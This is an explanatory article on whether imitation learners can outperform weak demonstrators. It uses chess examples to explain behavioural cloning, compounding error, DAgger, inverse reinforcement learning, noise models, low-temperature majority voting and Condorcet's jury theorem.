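# Imitation learning from low-quality demonstrations: when a learner can exceed its demonstrators and when it cannot

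## What imitation learning copies, and what counts as doing better

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of how others performed it. Each example pairs a situation with what someone did in it, and the program learns to respond the same way. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when a driving system called ALVINN learned to turn camera images into steering commands, and engineers have since applied it to robots, video games, medical treatment and text. It is attractive because nobody has to define good performance, and the program does not have to discover it through thousands of failed attempts.

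An imitation learner depends on its examples. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that such a learner is not generally meant to outperform whoever it copies. If the demonstrators are bad at the task, the learner usually will be too, but there are exceptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on the games of weak amateurs, and some of the models played better than any player in the data. Whether a learner can do this depends on the kinds of mistakes in the data, and whether it counts as a success depends on whom the learner is compared with.

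### The vocabulary, in a chess game

A *situation* (most papers say "state") is everything relevant to the next decision. In chess, that is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant rights and the history of repetitions. An *action* in chess is a legal move, and the opponent's reply produces the next situation. A *reward* is a number attached to each step. In chess it is zero until the game ends, then 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The *return* is the total reward of one episode, so in chess it is the result of the game.

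A *demonstration* is a recorded episode, here the list of moves from one game, and a *demonstrator* is the person or program who played it. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", whatever the quality of the play. Zhang and colleagues use the word for every player in their data, including those in the bottom rating bands.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, written π(a|s). Probabilities are needed because people are inconsistent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same amateur chess player won't always choose the same move in the same position. A policy's quality is its expected return, J(π), the average result over many games. In chess, this equals the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing, and it depends on the opponent.

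### Training by prediction

*Plain imitation*, also called behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the recorded action and then acts by sampling from the predictions. The model sees a position and spreads 100% of probability over the possible moves. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the human actually played. A probability of 0.5 on that move costs 0.69, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all *N* recorded moves, which is the formula that the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives for modern behavioural cloning:

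$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

This average is the *cross-entropy* between the recorded moves and the predictions. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives it from the probability of a whole episode, which is the chance of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action, times the chance of each next situation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the terms for the starting and next situations are constant because they do not involve the policy. Making the whole record as probable as possible therefore only requires predicting one action at a time. This takes no model of the opponent, and because the formula contains no reward, it does not take the results of the games either.

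Suppose the same position occurs in 100 games. The player develops a knight in 50 of them, pushes a pawn in 30, and sacrifices a bishop in 20, and the sacrifice wins by force. A model that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% has an average penalty, or cross-entropy, of 1.03, the lowest possible. A model that puts 90% on the winning sacrifice and 5% on each of the other moves has an average penalty of 2.42, even though it plays the position far better. This happens because cross-entropy is the sum of the randomness in the players' choices, which no model can reduce, and the mismatch between their frequencies and the model's, which is zero only when the two agree. If the model can store a separate prediction for every situation, the best prediction for each action is the number of times players chose it in that situation divided by the number of times the situation occurred.

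With several demonstrators, the counts run together. The result is the *pooled behaviour*, a single policy that mixes all demonstrators in proportion to their data. If demonstrator *i* supplied a share $w_i$ of the record and meets situation *s* with frequency $d_i(s)$, then

$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)}$$

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of this kind, with weights that vary by situation. If two players contributed equally many moves but one of them reaches rook endgames three times as often, she supplies three-quarters of the pooled moves in rook endgames. Zhang and colleagues worked with a simpler case, in which all demonstrators meet the same situations and count equally. In that case, a learner with unlimited data and capacity learns exactly the plain average of the demonstrators,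 and sampling from that average never beats the best of them.

Real learners have limited data, and theory gives some idea of how quickly they approach the demonstrator's behavior with more data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound for a learner that chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. After *n* recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the learner's distribution over episodes and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Doubling the data halves the bound. Because the bound measures distance from the demonstrator rather than from good play, more games by a weak player only bring the learner closer to that player's weak play.

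The assumption of plentiful data is hard to meet in chess, because most positions after about move 15 occur only once in a record and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Even the best predictors of human moves are often wrong. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026; not the ChessFormer of Zhang and colleagues) reports 57.1% accuracy for a model called Maia-3. That is better than it looks, because even a perfect copy of the pooled behaviour could guess the move only half the time in the position above. For some purposes, copying errors is the goal. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the objective of the earlier Maia-2 as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included.

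### Temperature

Sampling from the predictions is one way to act on them. A setting called *temperature*, written T, gives others. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)^{1/T}}$$

For the position with three candidate moves, this gives:

| Temperature | Knight move | Pawn push | Winning sacrifice |
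|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always takes its most probable action, which is the most common move in the record but not necessarily a good one. In this case, the model almost never plays the winning move at a low temperature.

The formal definition in Zhang and colleagues differs slightly. It exponentiates the probabilities themselves, exp(p/T), so a temperature of 1 would turn 50/30/20 into roughly 39/32/29 instead of leaving it unchanged. As T approaches zero, both formulas put all the probability on the most common action, but they give different probabilities at the same intermediate temperature.

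### Chess ratings

Chess players measure strength by rating, and the oldest system in wide use is Elo. A rating means nothing alone. The difference D between two ratings predicts the *expected score* of the stronger player, with a draw counting as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, the same figure as in the official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023). Over 100 games, that could be 66 wins, 20 draws and 14 losses. A 400-point gap gives 0.91. Real results follow the curve only roughly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found 836 games with a gap of exactly 400, and the favourites scored 88.2% in them.

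After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players below 2400. With that value, a 1500 player gains about 15 points for beating a 1700 player and drops about 5 for losing.

Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, objected that Elo treats every rating as equally precise, whether it is based on ten games or a thousand. His Glicko-2 system gives each rating a *rating deviation*, and the range within two deviations of the rating is a 95% interval. It also tracks how erratic a player's results are, so that a sudden improvement changes the rating faster. If a model is rated 1550 with a deviation of 50, its interval is 1450 to 1650, so we can't yet say with confidence that it is stronger than a demonstrator whose true strength is 1500.

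Lichess, the free chess server that supplies the games for much of this research, rates players with Glicko-2. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500, which is also close to the median rating, and Lichess ratings are not interchangeable with those of FIDE or other servers.

### Four marks to measure against

Suppose three players contribute equally to a record of games, and their average scores against the same opponent are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. In Elo terms, the first is about 149 points weaker than the opponent, the second is about 72 points weaker, and the third is level. A learner trained on their games scores 0.45 against that opponent, which is better than the players' average of 0.40 but worse than the best player's 0.50.

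The learner has beaten the *average demonstrator*, who scores 0.40, but not the *best demonstrator*, who scores 0.50. It cannot beat the *best episode in the record* if any of the three demonstrators ever won a game, because a win has a return of 1 and no policy can average more than that. The best episode is a more useful benchmark in tasks with open-ended scores, though one lucky run can still score higher than even a perfect policy would on average.

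The last benchmark is *optimal play*, the highest expected return that any policy could reach. Chess has a precise version, the minimax value of a position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) counted a move as a blunder if it worsened this value for the player who made it. Computing the value is infeasible for most positions, but for those with six pieces or fewer, computers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the answers in a table. Even in these positions, avoiding blunders doesn't guarantee the highest return against humans, because two moves may both preserve a draw against a perfect opponent while only one sets a trap that human opponents often fall into.

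Many of the disputed claims about "beating the experts" switch the standard of comparison without notice. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" relative to the best demonstrator, and Abreu and colleagues keep that definition. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports a learner that was trained on noisy demonstrations and averaged between roughly 8,900 and 12,400 points on the video game BeamRider, where the expert had 1,918. That comparison uses one expert's average score. A robotics paper, *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), states that methods that rank demonstrations can surpass "the best available demonstration", which sets the standard at the best episode. One person can call the learner with 0.45 better than its teachers while another calls it worse, and both can be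 right because they are using different standards. In the strict sense, *exceeding the demonstrators* means scoring higher than the best individual demonstrator.

### How a record can be poor

Low-quality data can have several different defects, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Suppose that in some position only 40 of 100 players find the right move. If the other 60 are spread evenly over twenty wrong moves, the right move is still by far the most common. If all 60 make the same tempting capture, the most common move is a mistake, even though the error rate is the same.

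The scattered errors are *random slips*. Researchers model them by having the demonstrator act at random with some small probability and act well otherwise. They like this model because it is easy to write down and simulate, but it makes people look better than they are. *AWLS* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, made its poor demonstrations by adding random disturbances to a skilled program's movements, but acknowledges that human operators make more structured errors, such as hesitations, repeated grasps and indirect paths.

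A learner can copy a *shared misconception*, an error common to its demonstrators. Chess gives good reason to expect these. Anderson and colleagues examined 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs in positions with few pieces, and found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock, so mistakes concentrate in particular positions. In some positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, so a record of better players would not have helped there. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model every demonstrator as a mix of one optimal policy and one bad policy that all the demonstrators share. In the harder of their two test settings, the optimal policy supplies only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's actions.

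Demonstrators can also have *uneven skill across situations*. Two chess players rated 1400 may have different strengths, one in the opening and the other in the endgame. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) therefore models each demonstrator's expertise as varying with the situation. Suppose the endgame player finds the right move in endgames 80% of the time, the opening player finds it 30% of the time, and both reach endgames equally often. A learner that imitates their pooled play will find it 55% of the time. In both the opening and the endgame, the stronger player's moves are better than the pooled play, but plain imitation has no way to identify which player to follow.

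Finally, a record may have *missing situations*. Even if every move in it is excellent, the learner has nothing to copy in situations the record doesn't cover. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the range of situations as part of data quality, alongside the consistency of the actions, and points out that with a fixed amount of data, a wider range leaves fewer examples of each situation. Small errors make the problem worse, because each one can take the learner further from anything its demonstrators met. Improvement can also lead the learner into unfamiliar situations. Beginners' chess games often end early, with a lost queen or a quick checkmate, so a learner that stops losing its queen will reach long, balanced endgames that hardly any of its demonstrators played.

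## Why a perfect copy is no better than its demonstrators

Suppose two chess players, A and B, reach the same position equally often. A's usual move there goes on to win 60% of the time, and B's wins 20%. A model that predicts the pair perfectly gives each move a probability of one half, so a program that samples from its predictions wins

$$\tfrac12 \times 60\% + \tfrac12 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

This is better than B and worse than A. More games would not help, because one half each is already the correct prediction.

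Zhang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of demonstrators and any reward. The perfect copy is the plain average of the demonstrators' policies, written $\bar\pi$. The expected reward in a situation is each action's probability times its reward, added up, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards. An average is never larger than its largest member, so for *k* demonstrators

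$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

where *R* is the average reward over a fixed set of test situations. The two sides are equal only if all the demonstrators score the same. The proof needs the demonstrators to meet the same situations and count equally, and Zhang and colleagues note that uneven weights might lift the limit. It also assumes that the program samples from its predictions as they stand. At a low temperature the program follows a different policy from the one it learned, and the limit no longer applies.

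This proof scores each decision on its own. In a real game each move affects which positions come next, so we also need the policy's *occupancy*, written $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often per episode the policy π reaches situation *s* and takes action *a* there. The expected return is the occupancy times the reward, added up over all situations and actions:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

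The averaging result also holds when A and B play the same number of complete games against the same opponent. The copy plays each first move as often as it appears in the record, so it reaches each second position as often too, and so on until the game ends. Its occupancy, and therefore its score, is the average of A's and B's. If A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.20, the copy averages 0.40, even though it may switch from A's habits to B's in the middle of a game.

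### Why real copies tend to do worse

No real model is a perfect copy, and its mistakes can do more harm than their number suggests. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) traced this to the fact that a model is trained on situations the demonstrator reached, but in use encounters situations its own earlier actions led to. A program that learned from a careful driver may drift towards the edge of the road, where the driver never went and so never showed how to get back. There it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

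Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Suppose an episode has *T* decisions, each worth between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the demonstrator *D* with probability ε in the situations that *D* meets. Then

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_D) - T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of *T* because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and another because that mistake can spoil up to *T* decisions. If a learner has a 1% error rate and gets every later decision wrong after its first mistake, it makes 7.2 wrong decisions on average in an episode of 40, and 25.3 in an episode of 80. A learner that recovered at once would average 0.4 and 0.8. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to known problems where the loss does grow with the square of the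 episode length.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with plain imitation. Then the learner acts for itself, and the demonstrator labels every situation the learner reached with the action he or she would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, retrains the model on everything collected so far, and repeats. In the early rounds the demonstrator can take some of the decisions, so that a clumsy first model doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

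$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_D) - uT\varepsilon_N - O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and *O*(1) is a constant that does not grow with *T*. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to *T*. If some mistakes are beyond repair, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator. It beat the earlier methods on both.

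For more than a decade, the *T*² bound was the standard theoretical argument against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, showed that it was too pessimistic for a learner trained on cross-entropy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, summarise the result. Let *h* be the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole episodes, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible return. Up to constant factors,

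$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi) \lesssim R_{\max}\left(\sqrt{h} + h\right)$$

and the square root drops out if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. With such a consistent demonstrator, *h* is roughly the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator at any point in the episode, and a learner that has departed can lose at most $R_{\max}$. The older bound fits this pattern. If every step can pay 1, then $R_{\max}$ is *T*, the probability of departing is at most *T*ε, and the product is *T*²ε. A chess game, however, is worth only one point no matter how long it lasts.

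The length of the episode also doesn't appear in the bound on *h* from the previous section. A longer game gives the learner more chances to go wrong, but it also contains more moves to learn from. For a set of a million candidate policies and 10,000 games, *h* is at most 0.0034 with 95% confidence. Ignoring constant factors, that puts the learner within about 0.003 points of a perfectly consistent player and about 0.06 points of an inconsistent one. Amateurs are inconsistent, so halving the guaranteed gap between them and the learner takes four times as many games.

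If the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, no method that consults the demonstrator interactively has a better worst case than plain copying. This result doesn't explain why interactive methods often do better in practice. Sriraman and colleagues mention one explanation from earlier work, that the learner often cannot represent what the demonstrator does. For example, a robot may have fewer senses than the person showing it the task.

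Robot actions are also continuous. A chess program can choose exactly the demonstrator's move, but a robot arm will always be off by some fraction of a degree, and the physics of the task can magnify the difference. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that some dependence on the task's length may be unavoidable, because training on demonstrations only ensures that the robot matches the demonstrator near the demonstrated paths, and a few large errors can make the motion unstable. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error can grow exponentially with length, and roboticists can slow the growth by having the robot commit to *k* actions at a time. For smooth, deterministic physics, the worst-case error of such a robot grows at least as fast as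 $(k+1)^{T/k}$, where *T* is the number of steps. Over 20 steps, this factor is about a million for *k* = 1 and 1,296 for *k* = 5. A policy that acts on old observations gets the same theoretical benefit, so the gain does not depend on committing to several actions at once. Another option is to round the actions to a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives a loss for this method that grows with the square of the length, provided that the physics is stable enough.

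These results bound how far the learner can fall below the demonstrator, but none guarantees that the learner will do better. With infinite data and no error, each bound reduces to $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_D)$, and the learned policy is the demonstrator's own. DAgger has the same limit. If a player rated 1100 corrects the model in every position it reaches, the model learns what that player would do there.

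### The limit for a learner that sees no rewards

A short proof shows that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on its demonstrators without information about the rewards. A more sophisticated algorithm than plain imitation might still get more out of the same demonstrations.

Suppose the learner *L* ends up with a different occupancy from the demonstrator *D*. Define a reward of +1 for every situation and action that *D* visits more often than *L*, −1 for every one that *L* visits more often, and 0 where they are equal. Then

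$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_L) = \sum_{s,a} \left(\mu_D(s,a) - \mu_L(s,a)\right) r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \left|\mu_D(s,a) - \mu_L(s,a)\right| > 0$$

So the learner scores worse than the demonstrator under this reward, and it cannot rule this reward out because it saw no rewards. Only a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy exactly does no worse under every possible reward, and that learner never does better either.

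In the position from the previous section, the players chose a knight move 50% of the time, a pawn push 30% and a bishop sacrifice 20%. A learner that always sacrifices differs from them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 in the probabilities of these moves. Under the reward in the proof, the players average 0.6 and the learner gets −1, a gap of 1.6. If we reverse the signs of the rewards, the learner comes out ahead by the same 1.6. The sacrifice in that example won by force, so the learner would have been right, but the list of moves would look the same if the sacrifice lost. Without information about rewards, there is no reason to expect that departing from the players' choices will improve the result.

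With several demonstrators, the learner might instead try to copy only the best one. In the example of A and B, suppose it cannot tell whose move wins 60% of the time and whose wins 20%. If it copies A alone, it either matches the better player or falls 40 percentage points short. Copying both equally always leaves it 20 points short, which is the smallest worst-case shortfall of any mixture. The average that Zhang and colleagues describe is therefore also the most cautious choice for a learner that doesn't know who is better.

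Sriraman and colleagues cite a result from Foster, Block and Misra that for any two policies, some reward makes the gap in return at least as large as the Hellinger distance between them, up to constant factors. The loss a learner risks by departing from the demonstrator therefore grows with the size of the departure, and is small when the departure is small.

An older method had the same limit. Abbeel and Ng described each situation by a few measurable *features*, such as a car's speed or whether it is off the road, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Their algorithm finds a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's, so its return matches too, whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire (2007) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this guarantee makes the learner do almost as well as the demonstrator,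 "but also almost as badly".

### Inferring the goal from the play

When rewards are missing, the learner can try to infer them from the demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, and the learner then maximises that reward directly. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They noted that all three face the same difficulty, because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

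Inferring a reward in this way assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. If a weak player's moves are optimal for the inferred reward, no policy can score higher than that player on it, and maximising it brings the learner back to the weak play. To improve on the player, the method has to treat some of the moves as mistakes and determine which ones.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. It shows that any reward can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. For example, a chess player who keeps losing the queen may want to win but be bad at chess, may want to make exactly these moves and be perfect at it, or may want to avoid them and always do the opposite of what would help. All three explanations predict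 the same games, so watching more games cannot show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. A realistic account of a human player has to list many human biases, whereas "the player wants to make exactly these moves" needs hardly more than the moves themselves. And for every realistic account, there is one of about the same complexity with the reward reversed and the planner reversed to match. The argument depends on a reasonable measure of complexity, and no one has settled what counts as reasonable. Still, it is hard to see which measure would favour the realistic account without assuming in advance that it is correct. They conclude that the method needs assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that can't be learned from observation alone.

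### When the demonstrators are trying to play well

The proof of this limit needs the freedom to choose any reward. In practice, demonstrators usually try to do well (chess players don't aim to lose the queen, for example), and rewards aren't chosen to punish the learner. A learner that makes use of this can get past the limit, but its guarantee then depends on the assumption it makes. Assumptions differ a lot in how strong a guarantee they support and how easily they fail.

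Syed and Schapire assume only that we know the direction of each feature, for instance that more speed is good and more time off the road is bad. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator. The opponent can choose any weights that add up to one, but none of them can be negative. Their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, moves weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. At the end it picks at random among the policies it found, and with enough demonstrations

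$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_D) + v^* - \epsilon$$

where ϵ is a small error and $v^*$, the value of the game, is never negative. Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.5 for speed and 0.7 for staying on the road, and some other policy scores 0.6 and 0.9. That policy is better by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are, so $v^*$ is at least 0.1 and the guarantee promises a real gain. If no policy improves on the demonstrator in every feature, $v^*$ is zero and the learner is only promised a tie. If we got a direction wrong, and the passengers would actually prefer to go slower, the promised gain may turn out to be a loss.

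An assumption about rewards does not always help a learner outperform its demonstrator. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* studies question answering and assumes that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a limited set of candidates. Training by prediction can fail in this setting. The paper gives a method that works, but it guarantees only that the learner will answer nearly as well as the demonstrator.

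Other assumptions concern the demonstrator's errors. Sriraman and colleagues suppose that the demonstrator follows a good policy but that, with probability η, its action comes from a source of noise instead. The learner tries to recover the good policy. Even if it knows the noise distribution exactly, the number of episodes it needs from a fixed record grows in the worst case in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where T is the number of decisions in an episode. For 40 decisions, this factor is about 84 if one action in ten is noise and about 11,800 if one in five is. If the demonstrator instead says what it would do in the situations the learner reaches, as in DAgger, the requirement grows only as a power of T.

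In their experiments, a student could far outperform its noisy demonstrator. In one, a small language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems with a larger model as its teacher. The researchers set the teacher's temperature to 4, at which it solved none of the test problems. Plain imitation also solved none, but the student learned to solve some with one version of their interactive method, in which it always takes its own most probable action and the teacher scores it. In another experiment, on adding 31 numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, the method reached perfect accuracy from a teacher with a noise level of 20%.

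If the learner doesn't know what the noise looks like, the good policy may be impossible to identify. Sriraman and colleagues recover it by assuming that the good policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and that

$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1$$

where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. Rearranged, this is 1 − η > ηρ, which means that the right action must be more common than the noise can make any wrong one. In the earlier example where only 40 of 100 players find the right move, η is 0.6. With the errors scattered over twenty moves, ρ is 0.05 and the left-hand side is 0.63, so the condition holds. With all the errors on one tempting capture, ρ is 1, the left-hand side is 1.2, and the condition fails.

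The learner cannot detect this failure from the moves. The same record of 60 captures and 40 other moves could come from players who know that the capture is right but slip 40% of the time, and for them the condition would hold. When the other move is actually the right one, a learner that assumes the condition holds will capture every time and never play the right move, which plain imitation would have played 40% of the time.

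## Choosing the most common action removes scattered errors

If the right action is more common than any single wrong one, a learner can take advantage of this without a special algorithm, by training with plain imitation and then acting at a temperature near zero, always taking its most probable action. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the demonstrators.

Suppose 100 amateurs reach the same position. Forty of them find the best move, and six other moves get ten players each. A well-trained model predicts 40% for the best move and 10% for each of the others, so its probabilities are vote shares. The best move starts out four times as likely as any rival, and a temperature of *T* changes that ratio to $4^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is 16, and the model plays the best move with probability

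$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 73\%$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio is about a million. Near zero, the model plays the best move practically every time, even though 60 of the 100 amateurs chose a worse one.

Now suppose that 40 players still find the best move, but 45 fall for the same trap and the remaining 15 split evenly among three other moves.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered errors | Best move, shared trap | Trap |
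|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| near zero | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, a slightly lower temperature still helps a little because it removes the three rare mistakes before the trap becomes the dominant choice, but at temperatures near zero the model always blunders.

A "majority" vote here only requires the winning move to get more votes than any other move. Zhang and colleagues imagine a novice who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. They expect the novice to outplay everyone in the room as long as most of the audience doesn't have a lapse at the same moment. That condition is too weak, because in the trap example the vote picks the blunder even though fewer than half of the players choose it.

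A player's vote can also be split between moves. Suppose two players each choose move A 51% of the time and move B 49%, and a third always chooses B. If each player cast one whole vote for their most frequent move, A would win two to one. Averaged across the three players, however, A is chosen only 34% of the time and B 66%, so the model plays B.

### Three results on low temperature

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about this mechanism. As in their averaging result, they score each decision separately and assume that data is unlimited and that all demonstrators face the same situations.

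They prove in their Proposition 2 that always taking the most probable action beats the best demonstrator if and only if the learner beats the best demonstrator at every temperature from some value below 1 down to zero. As the temperature falls, the learner's action probabilities approach those of the most-probable-action policy, so its expected reward approaches that policy's reward. If that limit is strictly above the best demonstrator's score, the learner's expected reward is also above it at all low enough temperatures. Conversely, the range of temperatures includes zero, where the learner always takes the most probable action.

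This reduces the problem to whether the most common action is good enough. How low the temperature must be depends on how close the vote is. A temperature of 0.3 makes an action with 40% of the votes 99 times as likely as one with 10%. If the second action has 39%, the same ratio requires a temperature of about 0.0055.

These figures use the standard temperature formula. The proposition also holds for Zhang and colleagues' version, which exponentiates the probabilities themselves, but that version can need a much lower temperature. In the example with scattered errors, it gives the best move a probability of only 23% at a temperature of 0.5, which is worse than plain imitation. The probability exceeds 40% only when the temperature is below about 0.22. The chess experiments in the same paper treat a temperature of 1 as the model's original distribution, which matches the standard formula.

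A learner can also outperform its demonstrators at a moderate temperature but do worse than them at zero, a possibility the proposition leaves open. If every demonstrator had the probabilities in the trap example and only the best move earned a point, each would score 0.40. By the standard formula, the learner would score 0.43 at a temperature of 0.5, but its score would fall to zero as the temperature approached zero.

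Proposition 3 concerns a single demonstrator who knows the right action but slips. With probability ρ this demonstrator picks uniformly at random among all the actions, and otherwise plays optimally:

$$\pi_\rho(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho}{|A|} + (1-\rho)\,\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and π* is the optimal policy. The random part adds the same amount to every action, so the optimal one stays in front for any ρ below 1. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A learner near temperature zero plays the best move always. A demonstrator this bad can therefore produce a perfect student, provided the slips really are uniform and there is enough data to tell 13% from 3%.

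A similar result holds in image classification, where the "action" is a label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy despite wrong labels, provided the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes. With *K* classes, this holds if fewer than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong, which is the rate at which the right label becomes no more common than any other. For 30 classes, that allows almost 97% of the labels to be wrong.

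In Proposition 4, there are *k* demonstrators, and the situations are divided into *k* regions. Each demonstrator plays optimally in one region and uniformly at random everywhere else. In any given situation, one demonstrator plays optimally and the other *k* − 1 choose at random, so their pooled behaviour is the same as that of a single demonstrator with ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten demonstrators and 30 moves, the best move again accounts for 13% of the choices and each other move for 3%, so a learner that picks the most common move plays optimally in every region. It exceeds every demonstrator if the test includes situations from at least two regions. If the test covers only one region, the learner ties with the demonstrator who plays optimally there.

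The weak point is the assumption that players guess uniformly outside their own region. If the nine outsiders never find the best move, and each plays the same wrong move more than one time in nine, that move becomes more common than the specialist's.

Demonstrators can also correct each other when none of them is right most of the time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two demonstrators who each usually choose a bad action, but not the same one. Suppose each plays the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake. A learner that copied only one of them at a low temperature would make that player's mistake every time. In an equal mix of their moves, the good move makes up 40% and each mistake 30%, so the learner would choose the good move.

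### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 study of juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form, in which voters choose between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right independently of the others, with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

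Chess positions usually offer many more than two moves, and weak players often choose the best one less than half the time. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to any number of options. The correct option only has to be more likely to get each vote than any single wrong one. If voters choose among four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the first is correct, it wins outright 77% of the time with 51 voters and 98% with 301. When the probabilities are closer, it takes many more voters to make the correct option a reliable winner. With three options at 34%, 33% and 33%, the correct one wins only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

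List and Goodin also note that when voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Similarly, a larger record makes the chess trap more likely to win the vote. With 100 recorded visits to that position, the trap gets more votes than the best move about 69% of the time. With 1,000 visits, it does so about 95% of the time.

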